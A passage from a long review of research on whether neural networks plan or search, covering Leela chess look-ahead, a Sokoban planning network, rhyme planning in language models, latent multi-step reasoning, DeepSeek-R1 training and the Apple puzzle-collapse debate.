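*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended these tests to puzzles of five and seven moves. Patching the target square of the fifth move usually lowered the odds the network gave to the right first move. Patching the target square of the seventh move had a small effect, and in one set of puzzles the probe located that move only slightly better than it did on a random network, so seven moves are probably close to Leela's limit. The head from the twelfth layer also carried information back from the fifth move and, in some puzzles, from the seventh, so the network seems to use the same mechanism to look different numbers of moves ahead.

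That mechanism is more specialised than it first appeared. Cruz sorted the puzzles by which moves land on the same square, and found that the head matters most when the opponent captures the piece that has just moved and the player then moves somewhere else. When the first three moves landed on three different squares, no head stood out. The opponent's reply lands on the first move's target in 83 per cent of the puzzles that Jenner and colleagues kept, compared with 47 per cent before filtering. Their clearest results may therefore reflect how Leela handles sacrifices more than tactics in general.

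Cruz also found that a probe could decode the opponent's future moves with high accuracy, but patching the squares of those moves had no clear effect on Leela's choice. The network may use this information less directly, or not at all.

The experiment most relevant to search used puzzles in which Leela's odds are split between two first moves, each leading to a different third move. Only about 600 of 4 million puzzles met the strict requirements. If Leela compares the two lines, disrupting the third move of one should raise the odds of the other's first move. Patching the third move often had this effect, which is some evidence that Leela compares alternatives. However, the effects were small, the groups Cruz analysed contained between 36 and 111 puzzles, and Cruz says that these methods cannot definitively separate planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

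*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a newer Leela network processes rival moves largely separately. Lin and colleagues broke the network's activity down into many simpler features and listed the 100 that most influenced each of its two top-rated moves. On average, the two lists shared only about 13 features, and about 3 when the network rated one move much higher than the other. Lin and colleagues call this parallel reasoning. But the output stage scores each move from the squares it starts and ends on, which already encourages separate processing. A network could also judge each move by a separate rule of thumb, without looking ahead.

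One of their examples shows how far this is from methodical search. White could give checkmate at once by taking a pawn with the queen, and a program that tested every legal move for checkmate would have found this. The network gave the move a probability of 28.8 per cent and gave a pawn capture a higher one, 35.8 per cent. The cause was White's own pawn on g2, which has no bearing on the checkmate. When the researchers removed that pawn, the probability of the winning move rose to 91.7 per cent, and suppressing the feature that detects the pawn had nearly the same effect.

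### Right answers that later layers override

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found that Leela sometimes ranks the right move first in a middle or late layer but not in its final output. They applied the output stage to the vectors after each layer to see which move the network would choose if it stopped there. They called the puzzles where the right move was lost "forgotten puzzles", and collected 8,648 of them using the same difficulty filters as Jenner and colleagues.

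Look-ahead still seemed to work in these puzzles. The target of the third move was unusually important, the head in the twelfth layer carried information back from it, and a probe could identify it with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent in puzzles that Leela solved. But the late layers increasingly favoured safe moves, and 87.3 per cent of the forgotten solutions involved a sacrifice.

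To test whether this caused the mistakes, Sandmann and colleagues steered the network by adding a fixed vector to its activations. The vector they added near the end of the network reduced the influence of the opponent's threats. Leela then solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles.

This is good evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the errors, but it doesn't show that steering only makes the network play answers it had already found. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the steered network solved 34.4 per cent of those that no layer had solved before. Puzzles reward aggressive play, so a more aggressive network should solve more of them even if it hadn't already found the answers. The steered network gained 519 puzzles but failed 129 that it had previously solved.

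When Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's training search on the forgotten puzzles, it put 93.1 per cent of its weight on the right move, so the training objective did not cause the error. The network overrides the right move mostly in its last layer, but that layer also adds about 600 rating points to its playing strength. Presumably, a preference for safety helps in most games but leads to the wrong move in these puzzles.

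Leela also has a second output that estimates the chance of winning from a position. In 97 per cent of forgotten puzzles, this estimate was higher after the right move than after the move Leela chose. But getting the two estimates means making each move on the board and running the network again, so Leela could not use the comparison to correct its choice within a single pass.

### Plans in a network that plays Sokoban

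The best evidence of search inside a network comes from a simpler game, Sokoban, in which a player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned the game by trial and error. "Model-free" means that its designers gave it no simulator of the game and no planning program. The network has three layers, each storing 32 numbers for every square of the grid. It runs all three layers three times before each move and keeps the stored numbers for the next move. It can therefore do only nine layers of sequential work per move, but it can continue a computation from one move to the next.

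Bush and colleagues guessed that such a network might plan by marking squares. They trained one probe to predict, for each square, whether a box would later leave it and in which direction, and another to predict how the player would enter it. Each probe had 160 parameters and received only the network's 32 numbers for that square. Each did far better than a similar probe that received the board itself. When drawn as arrows on the grid, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

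The routes also changed before the player moved. Some grew forwards from a box, others backwards from a target, and several could grow at once. In one example, the network first marked a short route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers made the player stand still for the first five steps, the predictions became more accurate with each extra round of computation, which suggests that the network was still working on its plan. The evidence that the network evaluates routes is weaker because it consists mainly of selected examples.

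They then tested whether the plans affect behaviour. They designed two types of level, each with a short route and a long one, and generated 200 of each type by rotating and reflecting the designs. In each level, they added the probe's vector for "never" to squares on the short route, and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. When they did this in the third layer, the player walked the long way and solved the level in 98.8 per cent of cases, and pushed a box the long way in 80.6 per cent. With random vectors, the figures were 27.8 and 4.1 per cent. The altered network's plan also changed to follow the long route, so the intervention had done more than force the first step.

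Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, gave teams of AI agents the trained Sokoban network and the research question, but not the original paper or access to the web. On average, the agents recovered 75.8 per cent of the original paper's findings. They did better on the findings from probes than on the others, and missed that the network plans from both ends. This is only weak confirmation, because the original paper was already public and may have been in the models' training data. Chung also worked on both studies.

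### How the network extends a path and leaves a dead end

Probes showed that the plans exist, but not how the network makes them. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the mechanism in a network of the same design. They hardly needed probes, because many of the network's channels have a plain meaning. A channel is a grid that holds one of the 32 numbers for each square. In a "box right" channel, a high number on a square means that a box there will be pushed to the right.

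Of the network's 96 channels, 59 were path channels of this kind. Erasing what they had stored from earlier steps reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent, while doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 per cent. Changing the channels directly also controlled the player's next action better than using the probes' vectors, especially for the player's own movements, where direct changes succeeded 53.2 per cent of the time and the probes' vectors 20.7 per cent. The probes had given weight to channels that only correlated with the plan, so even this successful use of probes mixed information the network uses with information it doesn't.

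The network extends paths using small grids of weights called kernels, which update each square using its neighbours. In a corridor with a box on square 1 and a target on square 5, the box needs a push to the right from squares 1, 2, 3 and 4. In a simplified version of the process, the network first marks square 1, because a box is there, and square 4, because the target is next to it. One kernel then extends the path forwards to square 2 while another extends it backwards to square 3, and the two halves meet. Weaker kernels turn paths around corners, so the network tends to extend a path straight until something blocks it.

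The same kernels apply at every square, so the network doesn't have to learn separately how to push a box in each part of the grid. They work like a rule with a variable for position. But the path grows by only a few squares at a time, so path merging, which doubles the distance each round, would be much faster on long routes.

The network can also store two plans for the same square. If one box has to move right across it now and another has to move down across it later, a separate long-term channel holds the second push until the first is finished.

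Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers in the path channels. When a path runs into an obstacle, the kernels that extended the path spread the negative number back along it, which erases the path step by step. Taufeeque and colleagues observed this in a large level, where a path growing back from the target reached a fork. The path went straight on, turned at a wall, and hit a second wall. The negative signal then travelled back and weakened the path at the fork, until the other branch replaced it and led to the box. When the researchers made the number at the second wall positive, the network kept the bad path and planned a route straight through the wall.

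They repeated this intervention in 512 levels, at places where a path had suddenly weakened next to a negative number. It prevented the weakening in 85.1 per cent of cases in the long-term channels, but in only 48.9 per cent in the short-term ones. They suggest that short-term paths often weaken because of competition instead. When two directions are possible at the same square, each suppresses the other, and the one that starts slightly stronger soon eliminates the weaker one. When the researchers cut the connections between two such channels, both routes stayed active.

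The network usually chooses the shorter route, though it doesn't appear to measure length. Like breadth-first search, it tends to find short routes first because they take fewer rounds to complete. To show this, Taufeeque and colleagues started the network with two partly drawn routes, of 13 and 7 squares. When each route was missing two squares, the network chose the longer one. When the longer route was missing three squares and the shorter was missing two, it chose the shorter.

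They found the main parts of this mechanism in four more networks that they trained separately, so it isn't specific to one training run. They haven't yet explained what determines when the network switches between boxes, or why a small change to an irrelevant obstacle sometimes changes the plan. The design also suits the game unusually well, since the network's memory has the same layout as the board and a push affects only neighbouring squares. Bush and colleagues did find signs of planning in a different kind of network and in a simple version of Pac-Man, but a language model's memory isn't laid out like the problem it is solving.

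### How the two networks score

The table applies the five criteria for methodical search to each network.

| Criterion | Leela's policy network | The Sokoban network |
|---|---|---|
| Holds distinct alternatives | Probably, for two lines in selected puzzles | Yes, until one path suppresses the other |
| Generates successors by rule | Partly: some heads follow the moves of a piece | Yes: the same kernels extend paths from any square |
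| Evaluates what it generates | Partly: where a line leads affects the choice, but late layers can override it | Yes, roughly: obstacles weaken a path and the strongest one wins |
| Keeps a record of what it has tried | No evidence | Partly: it stores unfinished paths but no list of failures |
| Makes its next choice depend on the result | No evidence | Yes: a dead end sends the search down another branch |

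Leela scores low on the last two criteria partly because of what researchers have tested. They have shown that its final move depends on where a line of moves leads. Nobody has shown that a result in one layer determines which line the next layers explore, as the fifth criterion requires. On present evidence, "look-ahead" describes Leela better than "search".

The Sokoban network does search, using a method it learned in training rather than one programmed into it. Its main weakness is in keeping a record of the search. Depth-first search keeps untried branches on a stack, but this network suppresses the path it rejects and has to rebuild it if the chosen path fails. Its paths also fade with distance. It was trained on 10-by-10 grids and failed on versions of a zigzag level larger than 15 by 15. Multiplying the weights that maintain its memory by 1.2 extended this limit to 25 by 25. Larger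 multipliers made the search unreliable, and on one 40-by-40 level the plan got stuck in a loop, which a list of visited states would have prevented.

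## Do language models plan ahead before they write?

The Sokoban network could store a plan on squares that a box had not yet crossed, but a language model has no vectors for tokens it has not yet written. Most of its training rewards it only for predicting the next token, so it could in principle write every sentence without representing how the sentence will end.

Rhyming verse is a good place to look for such a representation, because the last word of a line has to rhyme and the words before it have to lead up to it.

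### Choosing the rhyme first

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how the company's researchers looked for plans in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it replied with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers had set out to show that the model didn't plan, and they expected it to write word by word and pick a rhyme only at the end of the line.

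To interpret the network's activations, the researchers trained a more readable substitute for part of it, made up of 30 million features. Most features are inactive on any given text, and many represent something a person can name, such as a word or a sound. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active on the newline token, before the model began writing the second line.

The researchers then changed these features in the original model. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they injected a feature for "green", taken from another poem, it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and didn't rhyme. They injected "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the line ended in the injected word in 70 per cent of cases. In the carrot poem, changing the features at any token other than the newline had no effect.

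The model changed the earlier words in the line to lead up to the injected word, so the injection did more than force that word in at the end. In a poem about moonlight, "the peaceful night" became "the path of a lone white rabbit". In the carrot poem, the "rabbit" features also made "like" more probable, and "like" begins the comparison that ends in "rabbit".

The researchers found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. Either the model doesn't always plan, or the features don't capture all of its plans. Anthropic acknowledges that the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts.

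*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a later study of newer Claude models, uses a different tool. For each word in the vocabulary, it finds a direction in the activations that tends to make the model produce that word, immediately or later in the text. After the line "The soldier marched into the night", the direction for "fight" was strong at the start of the second line, which the model wrote as "Prepared to face the coming fight". When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light" in the activations, "coming fight" became "morning light", so changing the planned rhyme also changed the word before it.

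### What counts as a plan

Finding a future word in the activations doesn't prove that the model planned it. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict many of its future tokens from its activations, even though the task needs no planning.

They therefore define latent planning by what a representation causes, and they set two conditions. The first, forward planning, is that a representation of a word or concept causes the model to produce that word or concept later than the next token. The second, backward planning, is that the same representation causes the model to write a context that suits the word or concept. Suppose a model already represents "Austin" when it processes "Texas" in "The capital of Texas is Austin". If this representation leads the model to write "Austin", the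 model meets the first condition. It probably doesn't meet the second, because "is" would come next whatever the capital was.

Hanna and Ameisen's simplest test requires a model to plan one word ahead. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the next word should be "an" if the noun will be "accountant". They tried such prompts on five Qwen-3 models, ranging from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. All five were usually right when the correct article was "a", which is more common, but the two smallest always wrote "a". Only the 14-billion-parameter model got "an" right more than 80 per cent of the time.

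The smaller models failed even though they could compute the answer. In a similar test where four of five dogs went away, some models could compute that one remained but still wrote "there are 1 dog".

The 14-billion-parameter model had features for "accountant" that were active before it wrote the article. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models also had them, but less reliably. Setting these features to zero caused errors on prompts that need "an", and multiplying them by five corrected many existing errors. These effects could have arisen only because the vector for "accountant" happens to resemble the one for "an", so Hanna and Ameisen repeated the test with all other features frozen. The effects became much weaker, so much of the influence passes through other features, such as those that favour "an" directly.

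This barely meets both conditions. A model might instead store "an accountant" as a single phrase, although that explains "is 1 dog left" less well.

### The same rhyme by different routes

The Qwen models did worse on couplets, which require a longer plan. The largest model produced a proper rhyme about 60 per cent of the time. Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the features for the first line's rhyme sound and boosted those for a different sound. The larger models then switched to the new rhyme in up to about 40 per cent of cases, which is evidence of planning.

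A test for backward planning used the second lines that the models had written under this intervention, with the last word removed. If those lines had been building up to the new rhyme, a model steered towards that rhyme should have finished them more easily than the original lines. There was no clear difference. The models seemed to write most of the second line with little planning. Near the end of it, they attended back to the end of the first line and retrieved the sound for the rhyme.

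The models sometimes planned over short distances. For instance, the 14-billion-parameter model sometimes had a feature for "night" active before it wrote "in the night". Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary training puts little pressure on a model to plan further ahead, because the training text always supplies the correct previous words. A model that wrongly predicts "a" still receives "an" before it has to predict "accountant". Reinforcement learning may encourage planning more, because it makes a model continue from its own mistakes.

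In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) studied where in the text information about the coming rhyme appears in three families of open models with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, a simple probe on the newline token predicted the rhyme much better than one on the token after it. On ordinary prose, probes for the word eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies, so the models seem to gather this information specifically for verse.

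Ma and Rui got a different result with activation patching. They copied in activations from a prompt with another rhyme, either at the newline or at the last word of the first line.

| Model | Can a probe read the rhyme at the newline? | Does patching the newline change the rhyme? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | Yes | Yes, in up to 63% of completions |
| Qwen3-32B | Yes | Almost never |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Yes | Almost never |

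In the Qwen and Llama models, the rhyme changed only when Ma and Rui patched the rhyme word. Information about the rhyme is present at the newline, but these models don't use it there. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) had found in *What's the plan?* that most open models they tested similarly rely on the rhyme word. In Gemma, the position that controls the rhyme shifts from the rhyme word to the newline around layer 30, and Ma and Rui traced most of this shift to five attention heads.

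The Gemma figure comes from only five pairs of prompts, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 48 to 78 per cent, and it measures how the line ended, not whether the earlier words led up to that ending. Still, the contrast with the other two models is large, and size alone can't explain it, because the Llama model has more than twice as many parameters as Gemma. Probe results or good rhymes would have suggested that all three models plan at the newline. But a model can rhyme well without planning, by using the earlier text when it reaches the rhyming word.

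### Two candidate words are not a search

"Rabbit" and "habit" were both active before Claude wrote its line, and when the researchers suppressed "rabbit", Claude used "habit" instead. So the model held two distinct alternatives, which is the first requirement for a search. The features for the rhyme sound also produced these candidates fairly systematically.

None of these experiments on verse showed a model evaluating candidate words by working out what lines they would lead to. The model may have chosen "rabbit" over "habit" simply because the first line mentions a carrot. That would be one weighted choice, much like the choice among tokens at the end of every forward pass. To search, the model would have to work out what sort of line each word allows, compare the results, and reject any word that doesn't allow a workable line.

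A plan needs only a target, so someone who writes a speech to end in a toast is planning, even if they never considered another ending.

An experiment could test whether a model does more than pick a target rhyme in advance. Researchers would need couplets whose most obvious rhyme turns out not to fit any sensible line. They would then check whether the model drops that rhyme for another, and whether it keeps the bad rhyme when they hide the evidence of the misfit. Taufeeque and colleagues did essentially this in Sokoban, where the network kept a blocked path when they altered the signal from a wall.

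### How far ahead a chain of thought is settled

A model's answer might already be determined before it starts writing out its reasoning, in which case the written reasoning would contribute little to the answer. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this on 12 tasks, using Qwen3-32B and a smaller model they had trained on those tasks. They trained probes on the model's activations at each point in the text to predict the final answer, the next few tokens and the total length of the reasoning.

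In one task, the model has to say whether a digit occurs an even or an odd number of times in a sequence. The model counts in writing, but it could in principle work out the answer early because the whole sequence is in the prompt. With one digit left to check, the probe gave the right answer a probability of 51 per cent in both models, which is about chance. After the last digit, the probability was 97 per cent in the specially trained model and 94 per cent in Qwen. In another task, the model traces edges to determine whether two points lie on the same loop, and the probe detected the answer only when the trace was almost complete.

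On questions of general knowledge, however, the probes could often guess the answer from the first few tokens of the reasoning. But on almost all tasks these guesses were less accurate than the answers the model gave when it had to reply immediately, so Xu and colleagues interpret the early signal as a vague impression of the answer. They could still use it to skip the written reasoning whenever the probe was confident. This happened on 16.2 per cent of one set of common-sense questions, and average accuracy over all the tasks barely fell.

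The failure on counting is only moderately strong evidence against planning. A probe can miss information stored in a form it can't read, and this kind of counting is known to be hard for a transformer to do in one pass. A model can also have a plan without having the answer, just as someone adding up a long bill knows every step to take but not the total. The probes could in fact predict tokens further ahead on the counting and loop tasks, where the written steps follow a regular pattern.

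So these models may represent what they will do next without representing the result. Anyone searching also doesn't know the result yet, since they wouldn't need to search if they did.

### Joining two facts without writing the middle one

Models can also work through intermediate steps without writing them down. To complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a model can first infer Texas and then recall that its capital is Austin. But Dallas and Austin appear together in many texts, so the model could also produce "Austin" by association. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues addressed this by excluding questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in training.

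Another solution is to invent the facts. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) gave models, including GPT-4o, further training on made-up facts. The models failed to combine two invented facts without writing the middle step, but could succeed when one was a real fact from their original training.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain such failures well in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*. They trained eight-layer transformers on invented facts of the form A→B and B→C. The networks learned every fact on its own and some also as parts of two-step questions. They answered new two-step questions correctly if the second fact had appeared in other two-step questions during training. Otherwise they stayed near chance, although they could state both facts separately.

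To get from A to C, a network has to find B in its lower layers and then use B's vector to look up C in its upper layers. But when it learns B→C as a separate fact, the lower layers do the look-up and the upper layers learn only to pass the answer on, so the fact is stored where the second step can't use it. When Zhang and colleagues made the upper four layers share their weights with the lower four, the networks succeeded on every type of question. The vector for B had been usable all along, so blending wasn't the problem.

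Large models have become much better at combining real facts. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, asked models questions such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died. (Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon.) The models had to answer immediately, and always guessing the most likely answer would have scored below 5 per cent.

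| Model | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

No model did much better than chance with four steps, and Opus 4.5 did worse than the older Opus 4. Gemini has no setting that turns its written reasoning off, so Greenblatt used a workaround and counted any answer that came with visible reasoning as wrong. That leaves a small chance that some reasoning went unseen. The figures date from January 2026, and stronger models have come out since.

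Gemini's scores also depended on filler text that Greenblatt added after each question, the numbers from 1 to 300. This raised the two-step score from 46 to 60 per cent and the three-step score from 18 to 34 per cent. The numbers contain no information about the question, but they give the model several hundred more vectors to compute with in parallel.

In a further test, Greenblatt put tables of the relevant facts in the prompt. When the prompt repeated the question and the tables, Opus 4.5 answered all the two- and three-step questions correctly and more than 75 per cent of the four-step ones. The model can therefore do four dependent look-ups in one pass, and much of the difficulty must lie in retrieving facts from the weights at the right moment. *Omanic* (2026) supports this conclusion. Without written steps, models got only about 60 per cent of the combined questions right, even when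 they had answered every component question correctly.

Interventions show that models use intermediate steps that they don't write down. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude answers 8, and the word "spider" appears in its middle layers. Swapping "spider" for "ant" in those layers changes the answer to 6. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that such swaps produced the matching new answer in 54 per cent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The model was probably using the animal to find the number, rather than relying on a "spider" vector that already contained some of the answer "8", because swapping the animal took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answer did.

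Opus 4.5 can also chain calculations. Given (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, it reaches 21, then 42, then 49 at later and later layers. This is serial reasoning inside a single pass, but it involves no choice between branches, and neither did tracing the star graphs, which GPT-5.4 could do for seven steps.

When the researchers removed the strongest of these word directions throughout Sonnet 4.5's middle layers, the model's accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero, but its performance on tasks such as judging the sentiment of a text barely dropped. Performance on school-level maths problems fell much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly, presumably because it could then read the intermediate results in its own text.

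## Do reasoning models search methodically when they think in text?

A model that writes out its steps doesn't have to fit a whole search into one forward pass. It can read intermediate results back from its own text and use the text as a record of what it has tried, as Ma and Sojoudi's network did. The critique's fourth premise, that networks recall something similar and adapt it, suggests that models won't use their text this way. If so, a long chain of thought would look like problem solving, with false starts and corrections, but the answer would come from the nearest match in memory.

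### Training on answers that a program can check

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes how one model learned to write such chains of thought. Researchers at DeepSeek, a Chinese company, began with an ordinary language model and gave it problems in mathematics, programming and logic whose answers a program can check. They told it to write its reasoning before its answer. They rewarded it for correct answers and for following this format, and neither reward depended on the content of the reasoning.

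For each problem, the model writes 16 attempts. If attempt *i* earns a reward of *r*ᵢ, its advantage is

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of all 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of all 16 rewards).

Training makes the text of attempts with a positive advantage more probable and the text of the others less probable, while limiting how much the model can change at once. Suppose four attempts are right and get a reward of 1, and twelve are wrong and get 0, ignoring the format reward. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the advantage is 1.73 for each right attempt and −0.58 for each wrong one. If all 16 are wrong, none is better than the mean, and the model learns nothing from the problem. The method therefore needs a model that already succeeds sometimes. The star-graph models in *The Depth Ceiling* had a similar difficulty because they weren't rewarded for partial progress.

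This procedure can favour backtracking even though nobody asks for it. An attempt with an early mistake usually ends in a wrong answer unless the model notices the mistake and goes back. Among attempts that contain mistakes, the rewarded ones therefore tend to contain corrections too, so training makes corrections more probable. It does much less to encourage orderly search. An attempt that goes through five approaches in turn gets the same reward as one that tries the same bad approach three times before finding a good one, as long as both reach the right answer within the length limit.

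The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, made about 5.3 million attempts over 10,400 training steps. Its score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Its answers grew much longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. In the best-known example, an intermediate version stopped partway through an equation with nested square roots, wrote "Wait, wait" and began the derivation again.

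DeepSeek-AI concludes that the model taught itself reflection and "systematic exploration of alternative solutions". The word counts are weak evidence that the exploration was systematic, especially since the counted words include "but" and "however". "Wait" was nearly absent at first and surged after step 8,000. The researchers doubled the maximum length of an attempt at step 8,200, so the extra room may explain some of the increase.

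### Where "wait" comes from

These habits were present before reinforcement learning. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's base model already wrote "aha" and "wait" when it worked on 500 mathematics problems. After reinforcement learning, that model became R1-Zero, which reflected more often, but its reflections didn't necessarily go with higher accuracy.

*Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough study of the word "wait". It examined 18 models that had gone straight from ordinary training to reinforcement learning and had hardly ever written the word before reinforcement learning. Their accuracy on a standard set of mathematics problems rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but 17 of the 18 still wrote "wait" less than once in 20,000 tokens. One model's accuracy rose from 10.8 to 91.4 per cent, and it used the word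 four times in 2.4 million tokens. The models didn't replace it with other openers such as "hold on" and "let me check".

By contrast, 13 of 14 models began to use the word when developers trained them on the written reasoning of other models. OLMo-3, whose developers published every stage of its training, began to use it when they added such reasoning to its data. Reinforcement learning then more than doubled how often it used the word.

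So a model can improve enormously at mathematics without visibly backtracking. These models may backtrack using different words, but it seems at least as likely that they mostly learned to make fewer mistakes along a single line of reasoning. Models that do write "wait" are largely imitating text in which someone else backtracked. This fits the recall premise rather well, but the imitated habit still counts as checking if it responds to errors.

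Kou and colleagues also tested this by giving models either a correct partial solution or the same solution with one arithmetic error added. They counted how often a word such as "wait", "hmm" or "actually" followed within two sentences. After reinforcement learning, OLMo-3's use of these words distinguished the two cases better, but the model also used them more often when nothing was wrong. The words therefore carry some information about errors, but counting them doesn't measure how much a model searches.

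### Four puzzles and a collapse

The most famous case against reasoning models is *The Illusion of Thinking*, a June 2025 paper from Apple by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues. They tested the models on puzzles that they could make harder in small steps without changing the rules.

| Puzzle | Task | Shortest solution |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of *n* disks to another peg, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 moves |
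| Checker Jumping | Swap *n* red and *n* blue checkers on a line with one empty space | (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves |
| River Crossing | Get *n* actors and their *n* agents across a river, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless their own is there | 11 moves for three pairs |
| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of *n* blocks | Grows in proportion to *n* |

"The Illusion of Thinking" tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models with and without long reasoning, along with reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. Models without long reasoning did as well or better on easy puzzles, but reasoning helped on moderately hard ones. Beyond some puzzle size, which differed between models and puzzles, every model's accuracy fell to nearly zero. The reasoning grew longer as puzzles got harder, then began to shorten near the point of collapse, although most models were still well below their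 limit of 64,000 tokens.

Shojaee and colleagues also extracted the candidate solutions that Claude considered in its reasoning. On moderately hard puzzles, it went through wrong candidates first and usually found a correct one late, as a methodical search would. On easy puzzles, it often found the solution early and then continued with wrong ones, so it did not reliably recognize a correct solution. On the hardest puzzles, it often settled on an early wrong candidate and spent the remaining text on it, whereas a methodical search would have dropped that candidate and tried others.

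Critics replied within days. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment written mostly by the AI model Claude Opus, made three main objections.

- A full list of moves for the Tower of Hanoi gets very long, and models sometimes stopped on purpose, remarking that they didn't want to write it all out.
- River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three, yet Apple had marked models as wrong for not solving it.
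- Several models did very well on 15 disks when Lawsen asked them for a short program that prints the moves.

The second objection was right. A revised version of *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) drops those cases and points out that the models already failed at three pairs. The first objection is weaker than it looks, because by Lawsen's own estimate of ten tokens per move, 64,000 tokens are enough for 12 disks, but the models collapsed before nine.

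The recursive solution to the Tower of Hanoi appears in many textbooks, so a model that writes the program has shown that it knows the algorithm but not that it can search. The Apple team gives much the same reason for not allowing tools. But the argument also applies to their own test. Someone who knows the algorithm never has to choose between alternatives, so writing out the moves doesn't involve search either. The test measures whether a model can carry out a long procedure without a mistake.

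The models' chance of making an error on a given move evidently rises with the size of the puzzle, even when each move is no harder to work out. A small, constant error rate would also look like a collapse, since a solver that gets each move right 99 times in 100 would solve five disks (31 moves) about 73 per cent of the time, eight disks (255 moves) about 8 per cent of the time, and ten disks almost never. But a constant rate doesn't fit the results. With eight disks, the first error typically came around move 40. At one error every 40 moves, more than half of attempts at five disks would fail, yet Claude solved those almost perfectly. Claude also got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but made its first error before move 50 with twelve.

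Putting the algorithm in the prompt didn't help either. In both the Tower of Hanoi and the less familiar Checker Jumping, the models still collapsed at about the same puzzle size as without it. This is the study's strongest finding, and it concerns reliable execution, which methodical search also needs.

The point of collapse is not very stable, however. Language models normally pick each token with some randomness. When the Apple team turned this randomness off for DeepSeek-R1, the model collapsed at 4 blocks in Blocks World instead of 30. Because one setting can move the point of collapse this far, it is hard to interpret as a limit on what the model can reason about.

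### A second try at the same puzzles

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. To avoid the output length problem, they asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, starting each request from the position the model had reached. The model still began to fail at around eight disks. They then had two copies of the model take turns, and performance got worse. In most of these trials, the copies made no illegal moves but went back and forth between the same positions indefinitely. A list of visited positions would have prevented this, and the copies had a shared memory containing the earlier moves.

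The results for River Crossing were very different. When the test included only solvable cases, Gemini reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat that held four. It struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat that held three.

This is probably because the big puzzle needs no search. With four seats, one pair can take a second pair across, return together, fetch a third pair, and so on, and no actor is ever without their own agent. This takes 197 crossings for 100 pairs, and every one follows from the same rule. With three seats and five pairs, few sequences work, and a solver has to try possibilities and abandon most of them. So Gemini did better when it could repeat a pattern than when it had to search.

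These models are all from 2025, and later ones do much better on some of the same problems. For instance, newer models have also attempted Blocks World planning problems.

### An audit of written searches

Puzzle scores don't show which part of a search went wrong. Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli's definition of systematic exploration can be used to find out, because its requirements that steps be valid and that nothing be unnecessary apply to every state in a trace. A state is unnecessary if removing it leaves a valid trace with as many goals and dead ends as before. The definition treats dead ends as useful because they rule something out.

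This standard is too strict if taken literally. Breadth-first search on the report's example graph visits S, then A, then B, but no edge leads from A to B, so the trace would be invalid at its third state. The standard better suits a solver that follows one path step by step than one that switches between branches.

It is still useful for sorting errors. Lu and colleagues had six reasoning models write their steps in a fixed format so that a program could compare the steps with a correct trace. They collected examples of three kinds of failure.

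| Kind of failure | Examples |
|---|---|
| Invalid steps | Using a number twice when the rules forbid it; skipping part of the possibilities; backtracking to the wrong state |
| Unnecessary steps | Returning to states already tried; repeating a loop |
| Errors of evaluation | Working from an outdated state; miscalculating; giving an answer that contradicts the trace |

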